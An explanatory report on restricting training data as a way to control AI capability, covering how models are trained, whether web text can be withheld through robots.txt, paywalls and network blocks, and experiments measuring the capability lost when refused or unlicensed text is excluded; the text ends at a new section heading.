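# Restricting training data as a way to control AI capability

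## What does it mean to control AI by restricting its training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing in its knowledge by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters using a huge body of example text until the predictions are good. What the model can do afterwards depends on that text, the training method and the computing power used. Much of the existing policy on advanced AI targets computing power, for instance through export controls on chips. Restricting training data is the less familiar alternative, in which a government, company or rights holder keeps certain material away from developers, either to limit what their models can do or to get paid for its use.

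Developers train models on four kinds of data. They gather text from the public web with crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically. A website can ask developers to keep their crawlers away, but the request doesn't force them to. Developers also use private material, which they either license, as with a publisher's archive, or already have from their own users. They pay people to write good answers and to judge which answers are better. And they use synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote.

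### How a model learns, and from what

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage by far. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is the unit of text it works in, on average somewhat shorter than an English word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of T tokens, training lowers the quantity

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. No one has to label anything, because each text supplies its own answers. Almost any writing will therefore do, and developers use a great deal of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two V4 models and 33 trillion for the larger. The corpus consists of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, with particular weight on scientific papers and technical reports.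 Most of this is the sort of thing a crawler can find. Papers are a mixed case, since publishers put some on the open web and sell access to others.

Many developers now add a shorter stage called midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting text but the text is more carefully chosen. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. The team pretrained the models on 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge. They deliberately included instructions with example responses, and reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to teach it to handle long documents. Midtraining made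 up a larger share of the data for the Nemotron-4 models, at one trillion of nine trillion tokens, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025).

A model at this point can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training usually starts to fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to given prompts. The mathematics is almost the same as before. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model built for office tasks, still uses next-token prediction as the loss but counts only the tokens of the response. That model's SFT set held about 15,000 examples and 403 million tokens. Either people or models can write the examples. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), SFT teaches a model to follow instructions and format its answers, and Solar Open's developers added successful attempts from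 early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT examples.

Many training recipes next use preference data, which records which of two answers is better. Training on it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. According to the breakdown in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the preference set for Olmo 3's chat models holds roughly 260,000 pairs. Some of those pairs come from synthetic conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how much human judgement the set contains.

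In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from a reward that scores them. The developer has to supply the prompts and a way to score the attempts, which can be human judgement, another model, or an automatic check such as running a piece of code. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, including mathematics and coding, by SFT and then RL. It then merged the specialists by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. Distillation doesn't require the developer to have trained those other models itself.

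Crawled and licensed text goes mainly into pretraining, human answers and judgements into post-training, and synthetic data into any stage, though most heavily into the later ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the amount used in pretraining. One per cent of DeepSeek-V4's corpus would be about seven times as much text. But the volume of data is a poor guide to its importance. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their large reasoning model, partly because they ran each stage several times with different settings.

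### Four tests, and chips as the standard

A control point is an input to AI development that someone can withhold to limit what a developer can build. Whether a kind of data qualifies depends on four properties. Excludability is whether a holder can keep others from getting the data. Substitutability is how cheaply and fully other data, methods or computing power can replace it. Unlike the other properties, substitutability favours whoever is restricting the data when it is low. Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that a developer has the data or trained on it. Revocability is whether anyone can take the data back after it has been released, copied or used for training.

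AI chips are the obvious comparison, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why they lend themselves to control. Whoever physically holds a chip can easily exclude others by unplugging it, and a chip occupied by one user is unavailable to another. Large installations are hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 high-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Substitutes are scarce because TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A cloud provider can revoke access from a customer who rents chips or from an intruder. Chips already sold and shipped are harder to recall, which is presumably why the paper explores building remote enforcement into the hardware.

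Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI on detectability, excludability, ease of measurement and concentration of supply. They rate computing power high on all four. They rate data medium on excludability and ease of measurement, and low on detectability and concentration of supply. A holder can keep data private before publishing it, they note, but afterwards faces what earlier researchers named the "copy problem", because removing the original does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Data also takes up much less physical space than computing hardware. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's entire pretraining corpus would come to about 128 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives.

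Chips are also an imperfect control point. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, smuggling and small specialised models among the ways to get around controls on chips, and they admit that their focus on deep learning biases their analysis towards computing power. Chips are still the best available standard for judging data as a control point.

### The case for data as a lever

Despite those ratings, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue for governing data because it determines what a model learns, whereas chips only determine how much it can learn. Someone who wants a model to help design a weapon may fine-tune it on specialised material, and a rule about data can address that material directly. Such a rule can also take effect before training, whereas tests of a finished model come after. It can apply to the people who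 produce data, the organisations that aggregate it, the vendors who sell it and the developers who use it. Their proposals include hidden markers in sensitive documents, compulsory filtering, reports to a government auditor and identity checks on data vendors' customers. They also hope that careful selection of data will make models less likely to act against human intentions, though they do not claim that filtering can guarantee this.

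Hausenloy and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about scale. Larger models need more text, the supply of good public text is finite, and they cite an estimate that developers could exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Scarcity would then let policymakers slow the whole field. Their assumption that data needs grow roughly in line with computing power looks too strong. Drawing on the same line of research, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) report in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that the best model size and the best dataset size grow in equal proportion as computing power rises. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so data grows only as the square root of compute, and a hundredfold increase in computing calls for about ten times the text. A shortage would still constrain developers eventually, but later than a linear rule implies.

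Gupta and colleagues object to laws and orders of the time that singled out models by size or by training compute, typically at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. They argue that a small model with the right data can be capable and still fall below any such threshold. In one of their examples, a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the result shows that size is not decisive but doesn't show that data is. A more relevant example is a 7-billion-parameter language model that, after fine-tuning for answering questions from retrieved documents, outperformed the much stronger GPT-3.5 at that task. They also offer a thought experiment in which a model with trillions of parameters, trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Since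 existing law already covers classified documents, child sexual abuse material and personal information, they suggest extending it to training sets before creating new categories of model.

Gupta and colleagues make two observations that count against this. First, models can use documents that a user supplies after training, so material kept out of the training set may still reach the model. Second, models can work out things that their training data doesn't explain. Gupta and colleagues imagine a system that reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket, which neither book explains, so withholding a rocket manual would have achieved little. They acknowledge that their case depends on powerful models being unable to reason without having memorised information, and that it would need revisiting if that changed.

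Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that data has properties that make it hard to control, and these correspond closely to the four tests. Data is non-rival, meaning that one party's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, so an embargo has to bind every holder of a copy. Once online, it is often non-excludable, meaning that others can't easily be kept from using it. Copying costs almost nothing and loses no quality, which makes a leak almost irreversible. Developers can encrypt data and move it undetected. Models can also synthesise data, so a system outside the rules could generate the restricted material and pass it on to others.

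In 2024 they judged that synthetic data was not yet a viable alternative to human data. That judgment has held up better for web text than for post-training. The Olmo 3 team built SFT examples with long synthetic reasoning traces, so the substitution is well under way in post-training. For web text, *DeepSeek-V4* describes filters that remove mass-generated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models train on model output.

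Data is "often non-excludable", but not always. The think tank Open Future (2025) describes a paradox in which the open web is abundant and is the foundation of most generative models, yet access to restricted, proprietary data still gives an advantage. Conclusions about web pages that anyone can load apply poorly to a hospital's records, even though both are "data".

### Three aims and two questions

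People favour restricting training data for different reasons. Some want to slow the general progress of a rival company or country. Others want to keep a specific dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, out of models. Authors, publishers and artists mostly want to protect their income. Debates tend to treat these goals as the same, although a measure that serves one can do nothing for the others.

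Restricting training data can protect rights holders' income, limit a hazardous skill, or slow AI development, and a measure that achieves one of these may not achieve the others. A newspaper that sells its archive at a fair price to every developer willing to pay protects its income without slowing any of them down. Removing a narrow set of virology papers from training sets might weaken one hazardous skill, but it would leave general ability about the same and earn the virologists nothing. Refusing to license at all could slow a developer and cost the rights holder the fee.

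The aims also differ in how much leakage they allow. A rights holder does fairly well if the few richest developers pay, even if smaller ones copy for free. Slowing a rival requires preventing that rival from getting the data, whether directly or through intermediaries. Keeping out a dangerous capability allows the least leakage, because a single capable model outside the rules may be enough to cause the harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that rules against using information may hold back law-abiding and domestic developers while others ignore them. If that happens, a restriction meant to slow a foreign competitor gives it an advantage instead.

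Whichever the aim, whether a holder can withhold the data is a separate question from whether withholding it matters. Excludability, detectability and revocability affect whether the holder can withhold it, and substitutability affects whether doing so matters. A company can almost certainly keep its internal emails out of training data, but a developer with trillions of other tokens may not need them. Losing an encyclopedia might hurt the developer more, but nobody can withhold one that thousands of sites have copied.

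Evidence on whether withholding training data limits a model's capability is hard to find and easy to misread. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. Olmo 3 scored 78.1 on the 2025 problems of the AIME, a US mathematics competition, while Qwen 3 scored 70.9. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Olmo 3 scored lower, with 57.5 against 67.3. So a developer with far less text can come close overall and do better on some tests. But the comparison cannot show which text was dispensable, because the two teams used different methods and the synthetic examples in Olmo 3's later training stages may have made up for some of the difference in data.

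## Can text already on the public web be withheld from AI developers?

Web text makes up most pretraining data, and its owners have little physical control over it because a site that wants readers has to send its pages to strangers' machines, including crawlers. Owners can try to keep crawlers out with measures that range from asking them to stay away to requiring a login. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether someone has already copied the page.

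### How web pages become a training corpus

A crawler works through a list of web addresses, downloading each page and adding its links to the list. The large AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2007 and lets anyone download the results. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), one recent crawl took two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Common Crawl told a British consultation on copyright that its whole archive contains more than 250 billion pages.

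Raw crawls are full of menus, duplicates and junk, so dataset builders publish filtered versions. FineWeb is a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl with the duplicates removed, and FineWeb-Edu is the more educational part of FineWeb. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), a language model scored half a million snippets from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a model requiring less compute was trained on those scores to rate hundreds of millions more. FineWeb-Edu kept snippets scoring at least 3. The paper also reports that refined versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80 per cent of the training corpora of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

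Opting out does not remove copies that have already been made. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows a site's instructions at the time of its visit. If the owner later blocks it, the older captures remain. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, checked FineWeb-Edu against the instructions that sites had in place in January 2025 and had to discard 8 per cent of its tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a larger share when they sampled 25,000 addresses from each Common Crawl release since 2015. Over 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages. Their sample covered only the million most visited sites, which opt out more often than the rest, and that probably explains much of the difference.

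Filtering an old corpus also leaves much of the restricted text in place. Fan and colleagues searched for verbatim matches of 50 consecutive units of text with pages from the *New York Times* site. They found such matches in 0.354 per cent of documents before filtering and 0.267 per cent after, so about three quarters remained. Many of the remaining matches came from articles that other sites had republished.

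### Asking crawlers to stay away

The most common barrier, a robots.txt file, is also the weakest. It lists crawlers by name and says which parts of the site each should avoid, under a convention that dates from 1994. It works only if the crawler's operator cooperates, because a crawler that ignores the file can still download the pages. The site owner also has to know the crawler's correct name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5 per cent of websites banned crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not ban ClaudeBot, the one it documents. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt.

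The original robots.txt format can specify only who may fetch a page, but several newer signals let owners specify what may be done with it. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets an owner use a file, a page header or a tag to reserve the right to text and data mining. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line to robots.txt that can permit search and refuse AI training. These signals are no better enforced, however. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor with payment terms, calls a series of such files "declarations with nothing behind them".

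*Consent in Crisis* is still the main historical record of how fast these refusals spread. Longpre and colleagues pooled the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three open training corpora built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which gave 3,950 domains. They added a random sample of 10,000 others. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its domain fully barred at least one of the AI or archive crawlers they tracked. In mid-2023 about 1 per cent of all tokens were restricted. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent across the whole corpora and 20 to 33 per cent among the largest domains. Among the largest domains, the restricted share rose most for news sites, from 3 per cent of their tokens to nearly 45 per cent.

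Shares like these depend on what one counts. If rᵢ is 1 when site i refuses and 0 when it doesn't, and nᵢ is the number of tokens the site supplies, then

share of sites = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ, and share of tokens = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

The share of sites that refuse would match the share of text they hold only if refusing sites were no bigger than the others, and they are much bigger. Restrictive robots.txt files appeared on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 largest domains but on 3.4 per cent of a random sample. The share for all tokens is much closer to the second figure, which implies that most of the text is on small sites, where refusal is rare. Popular sites also refuse more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found GPTBot fully barred from 25.2 per cent of the thousand most visited websites and 10.6 per cent of the top million.

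### Who sets the signal

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, preprint, November 2026) shows that many of the site owners counted in the figures so far made no decision themselves. Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from recent Common Crawl data, a total of 3,445,751 reachable sites, and compared each robots.txt with the templates that software vendors supply. Opt-outs from AI training were rare, ranging from 0.70 per cent of sites in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs, 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, and between 15 and 20 per cent in the other three countries.

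One shop-building platform, Shoptet, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak figures. Archived copies show that a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, apparently through a single software release. Without that template, the Czech rate would drop to 0.84 per cent. When a vendor refuses on its customers' behalf unless they object, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when customers have to switch it on. A handful of companies could therefore change one setting and open or close a large number of small sites to crawlers that comply with such refusals. The law is unsettled on whether such a default counts as the site owner's own reservation.

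Lawenda also shows that using Common Crawl to measure opt-outs understates them, because sites that bar its crawler tend to be missing from it. He drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak registry and found that 4.30 per cent of the reachable ones opted out. Among those also on the Common Crawl list, the rate was 2.94 per cent, about a third lower.

His classifier rarely reports an opt-out that isn't there. It disagreed with the reference labels on only one of 300 test sites. Missed opt-outs are harder to rule out. The check for them found one miss in 100 sites, but opt-outs are so rare that the classifier could still have missed up to a quarter of them. A language model following a written guide produced the reference labels, so the classifier's agreement with them may also overstate its accuracy somewhat.

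### Do crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). Using traffic logs from 36 websites at their university, they changed the robots.txt of one busy site every two weeks. The first version had few restrictions. The next asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third allowed them a single directory, and the last barred most crawlers. For the last two rules, compliance is the share of a crawler's requests that went to permitted files. Averaged over types of crawler, compliance fell from 0.62 for the waiting rule to 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the ban. It varied widely among the crawlers that AI companies run.

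| Crawler | Operator | Promises to obey | Single directory allowed | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | yes | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Apple | yes | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | no | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | no | 0.000 | 0.028 |

These readings cover two weeks at a single site, so individual cells are noisy. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test on their own sites and also found that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's crawlers obeyed and ByteDance's did not. The two studies' results differ for Apple, whose crawler obeyed in Liu's test. Impostors might explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues also found scrapers using the names of more compliant ones. Together, the tests suggest that the best-known American developers mostly honour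 a clear, complete refusal addressed to their training crawlers.

Neither test reveals much about a crawler that doesn't identify itself. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's August 2025 report that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers with changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way for outsiders to detect this. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper a different set of invented details, then questioned 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a detail that only one scraper had seen, the text must have come through that scraper.

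Many of the scrapers posed as ordinary browsers. Chatbots also repeated details that Seiden and colleagues had served only to search engines, so a site that allows a search engine may also be supplying an AI company. Once a search engine or chatbot provider had indexed a site, adding a robots.txt ban or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the chatbots' answers. The experiment tested pages that chatbots look up while answering, not pages used for training, but the same middlemen could supply both. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data.

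### Terms of service, network blocks and paywalls

Terms of service can state a refusal in ordinary language, for instance by allowing academic use but forbidding use in a competing product. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricted 45 to 55 per cent of the tokens in their three corpora, many times the share restricted by robots.txt. Lawenda found opt-outs from AI training or data mining in the terms of fewer than 0.1 per cent of sites. The figures differ partly because Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling and weighted sites by how much text they contained. Crawlers mostly don't follow terms, so a court has to make a reluctant developer comply, and the owner has to discover the copying and pay for the lawsuit. A site's terms and its robots.txt can also be inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues found many sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt, and others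 with a restrictive robots.txt but no terms.

Blocking at the network level is the first measure that doesn't need the consent of the crawler's operator. Many sites route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which can recognise a crawler by its declared name, network address or technical fingerprint and send back an error, a puzzle or a fake page. This works only if the company cooperates and recognises the crawler. Liu and colleagues judged this protection stronger than robots.txt but found gaps in the lists of blocked crawlers. Sites also cannot use it to block Google's AI training without blocking Google search. Google-Extended, the name that sites use to refuse training, is an instruction to Google about pages that its ordinary crawlers fetch, not a separate crawler. Blocking the ordinary crawlers would remove the site from search results, which few owners will accept.

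Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It also began a trial of charging per crawl, in which the server responds to a crawler's request with a price and releases the page if the operator agrees to pay. This takes more cooperation than a block, since the operator must register, identify its crawler truthfully and accept the price. An operator that can get the page undetected has no reason to do any of this, so the scheme's earnings are limited by how well sites can block crawlers that don't pay. Network companies are now extending their blocks to software that fetches pages on a user's behalf. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), such traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. These fetches matter for training because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a page fetched for a user can end up in a chat log that the AI company later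 trains on.

A paywall that releases text only to logged-in subscribers is the strongest of the barriers. It works without the crawler's cooperation, as long as subscribers don't pass copies on. Many news paywalls are weaker because the server sends the whole article and a script in the browser then hides it, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full text. An investigation by *The Atlantic*, as summarised by the trade publication PPC Land, found millions of articles from subscription news sites in Common Crawl. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that its crawler never goes behind paywalls or logs in anywhere. His statement is compatible with the investigation's finding if the sites' paywalls were only scripts.

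Text behind a hard paywall can still reach AI developers through third parties. In July 2026 three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the training of its Gemini models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*, they allege that copies of their works on pirate sites and in subscription libraries entered Common Crawl and reached Google through it. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, the publishers could not have prevented the copying by changing anything on their own websites.

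### What happens when someone withdraws a dataset

Common Crawl is the clearest test of whether web text can be recalled, because it accepts removal requests and explains how it handles them. Skrenta writes that the archive files can't be edited after publication without breaking their integrity. The organisation instead leaves the pages' addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but anyone who downloads the old files still gets the pages. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, notes that the organisation had agreed to remove *New York Times* content and had confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, yet *The Atlantic* found material from both still available in November 2025. In June 2026, a lawyer for a trade body of American publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' content.

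Taking datasets offline has not worked much better. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, went online in 2020, and its main host took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from Danish rights holders. By then Meta had trained its first Llama model on it, and copies continued to circulate through file sharing. LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, went offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material. A cleaned version replaced it eight months later, but image generators trained on the original remained available throughout.

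In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in 2019. Both remained available through file-sharing sites and inside derived datasets, and researchers were still publishing work based on them in 2020. A company that trains in private has less reason to stop than these academics, who had reputations to protect and little to gain from old copies.

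### Who is held back

Barriers to crawling have the least effect on developers that collected the text before the barriers went up. A developer that collected news sites before mid-2023 keeps the articles, while one that starts today and respects robots.txt can't collect them from the sites. According to the complaint against Google, Gemini's lead engineer said, "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess." Newcomers' disadvantage is limited because they can still download old Common Crawl files, but they lose recent text and anything that only the incumbents' crawlers had reached. Some developers can pay for access, as OpenAI has done with publishers whose robots.txt files allow its crawlers and block its competitors'.

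Developers that obey crawling restrictions also get a different mix of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets rated highly for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. But the proportion of text good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose slightly, so losing good journalism does not necessarily mean losing educational text in general.

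Site owners argue that they shouldn't have to build barriers. In the letter Tobitt reports, publishers insist that copyright "is not an opt-out regime" and that Common Crawl gives companies building competing products work that was expensive to produce. Smaller sites also object because heavy crawling can overload their servers. Most of the artists in Liu's survey did not trust AI companies to respect a refusal.

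Researchers and archivists reply that they are being harmed by a dispute between publishers and AI companies. Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to AI. Yet among large sites that bar any of the crawlers in the study, 83.4 per cent of the restrictions extend to Common Crawl and 32.3 per cent to the Internet Archive. Skrenta defends open archives as a shared historical record that would otherwise be privately held. But publishers have a sound reason to block CCBot, since barring GPTBot achieves little if OpenAI can download the same page from Common Crawl. An archive that anyone can download cannot enforce a signal that permits research but refuses commercial training, though such a signal would suit both sides in principle. Common Crawl could admit only registered researchers, but that would end the open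 access that makes it useful to so many of them.

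## How much capability does a developer lose without restricted text?

The cleanest way to measure how much capability a developer loses by honouring every refusal is to train two models, one with the restricted text and one without, and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this at small scale. Others have trained full-sized models under restrictions and compared them with models that other teams trained without them, which is a less precise test but closer to what companies do. The restrictions in these experiments range from dropping 8 per cent of an English corpus to giving up almost the whole web.

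### Leaving out the sites that refuse

Fan and colleagues, who filtered FineWeb-Edu by the opt-outs of January 2025, call the cost of obeying them the data compliance gap. For any one test,

gap = (score after training on the full corpus) − (score after training on the filtered corpus).

To measure the loss, a developer can compare a model trained with the restricted text to one trained without it. The two models must have the same design, size and training procedure. The gap in their scores can differ from test to test and can change with the size of the model and the amount of training.

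The researchers first trained two models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Over ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered corpus 42.8, so obeying the opt-outs did not appear to reduce performance. The filtered model was ahead only because it scored 5.3 points higher on Winogrande, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the averages would be 41.4 for the full corpus and 41.1 for the filtered one, still a very small difference. But models of this size can't show much about the effect of filtering, because a model that is mostly guessing can't score much lower. Both scored about 20 per cent on a common-sense test with five options per question, which is what guessing would give, and 32 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four options.

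Fan and colleagues then removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which held another 4 per cent of the tokens. The average score was 42.6, and scores didn't fall even on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. They think republished articles and other sources made up for the loss. Gaps appeared on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to mislead a model.

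Their second method takes less compute. They took a model trained on filtered text and mixed the refused pages from one field back in for the last part of its training. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0. The score on a set of claims about science and public health rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or mathematics pages did not consistently raise scores in those fields.

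The paper concludes from this that specialised fields may need restricted sources, but the evidence is weak. PubMedQA's test set has 500 questions, so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers, and adding the medical pages slightly lowered the score in a shorter training run of 100 billion tokens. Medicine may also stand out only because far more medical text was added back, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science.

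Fan and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to larger models, which memorise more and do so faster. A quiz they built from *New York Times* articles gives some support for this doubt, because small models showed little of the knowledge that a large model might lose without restricted text. Their own models scored 28.9 per cent when trained on the full corpus and 27.5 when trained on the filtered one, where guessing would give 25. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 24.4 per cent at half a billion parameters to 36.4 at seven billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8 without seeing the articles.

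### The same filter on a larger model

Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, comes closer to resolving that doubt. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English sites that contribute the most text. If a site barred AI crawlers by then, they deleted the barred pages from every crawl back to 2013. They kept the text of sites whose file they couldn't retrieve. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The developers trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. About 40 per cent of the pretraining data was in languages other than English.

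The scores below are for models that have only been pretrained. The averages cover six tests of general language understanding and seven of factual knowledge. INCLUDE, one of the factual knowledge tests, covers regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | Language average | Factual average | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
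| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 50.6 |

At 8 billion parameters, Apertus performs about as well as Meta's Llama. At 70 billion, it still matches Llama on language but scores almost 8 points lower on facts. This is the pattern one would expect if missing sources reduce the capability of large models more than that of small ones.

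Other differences could also explain Apertus's lower score. Its training was spread over 1,811 languages and skipped about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens to keep the model from memorizing passages. Meta and Alibaba don't disclose their training data, which may differ from Apertus's in many ways besides the refused pages. Secret data isn't necessary for a better score, since OLMo 2, whose training data is public, beats the larger Apertus model by almost 7 points on MMLU with less than half the parameters. An 8 per cent cut in data seems too small to account for a 10-point deficit on MMLU, but confirming this would require training a second 70-billion-parameter model without the filter.

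After chat training, Apertus was also comparatively weak in mathematics and coding. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of its competitors had been through additional reinforcement learning, but Apertus had not.

### Using only openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule than an opt-out filter, which keeps every page whose owner hasn't objected. It includes only text that copyright doesn't protect or whose owner has given permission for any use. The collection holds 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, software code and the transcripts of more than a million videos. It excludes text whose licence forbids commercial use. It also excludes text written by language models, because nobody has established what licence such text can carry. These rules exclude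 most of the web. A search of 52 Common Crawl releases yielded about 260 million documents, whereas a single release now holds more than two billion pages.

To compare datasets fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. Their mixture, the Common Pile, beat the earlier openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, which takes web text regardless of licence, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model was ahead on MMLU and school science questions but did clearly worse on three tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect a shortage of relevant text. They cite research that links one of the three tests to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

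They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and token budget on more than half of the tests. It led by a wide margin in coding but was again weak in everyday common sense. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and other models trained on that many tokens.

Those rivals date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, though the Comma team warns against reading much into a comparison with a model trained on 18 or 36 times as many tokens. But a developer limited to open licences can't easily get more text. At four bytes per token, the dataset's 8 terabytes come to about 2 trillion tokens before cleaning, and the second Comma model already read some sources 16 times. The experiment shows that using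 only openly licensed text sacrifices little capability for a model on the scale of 2023, but a developer training at today's scale runs short of such text.

### What a pirated library added

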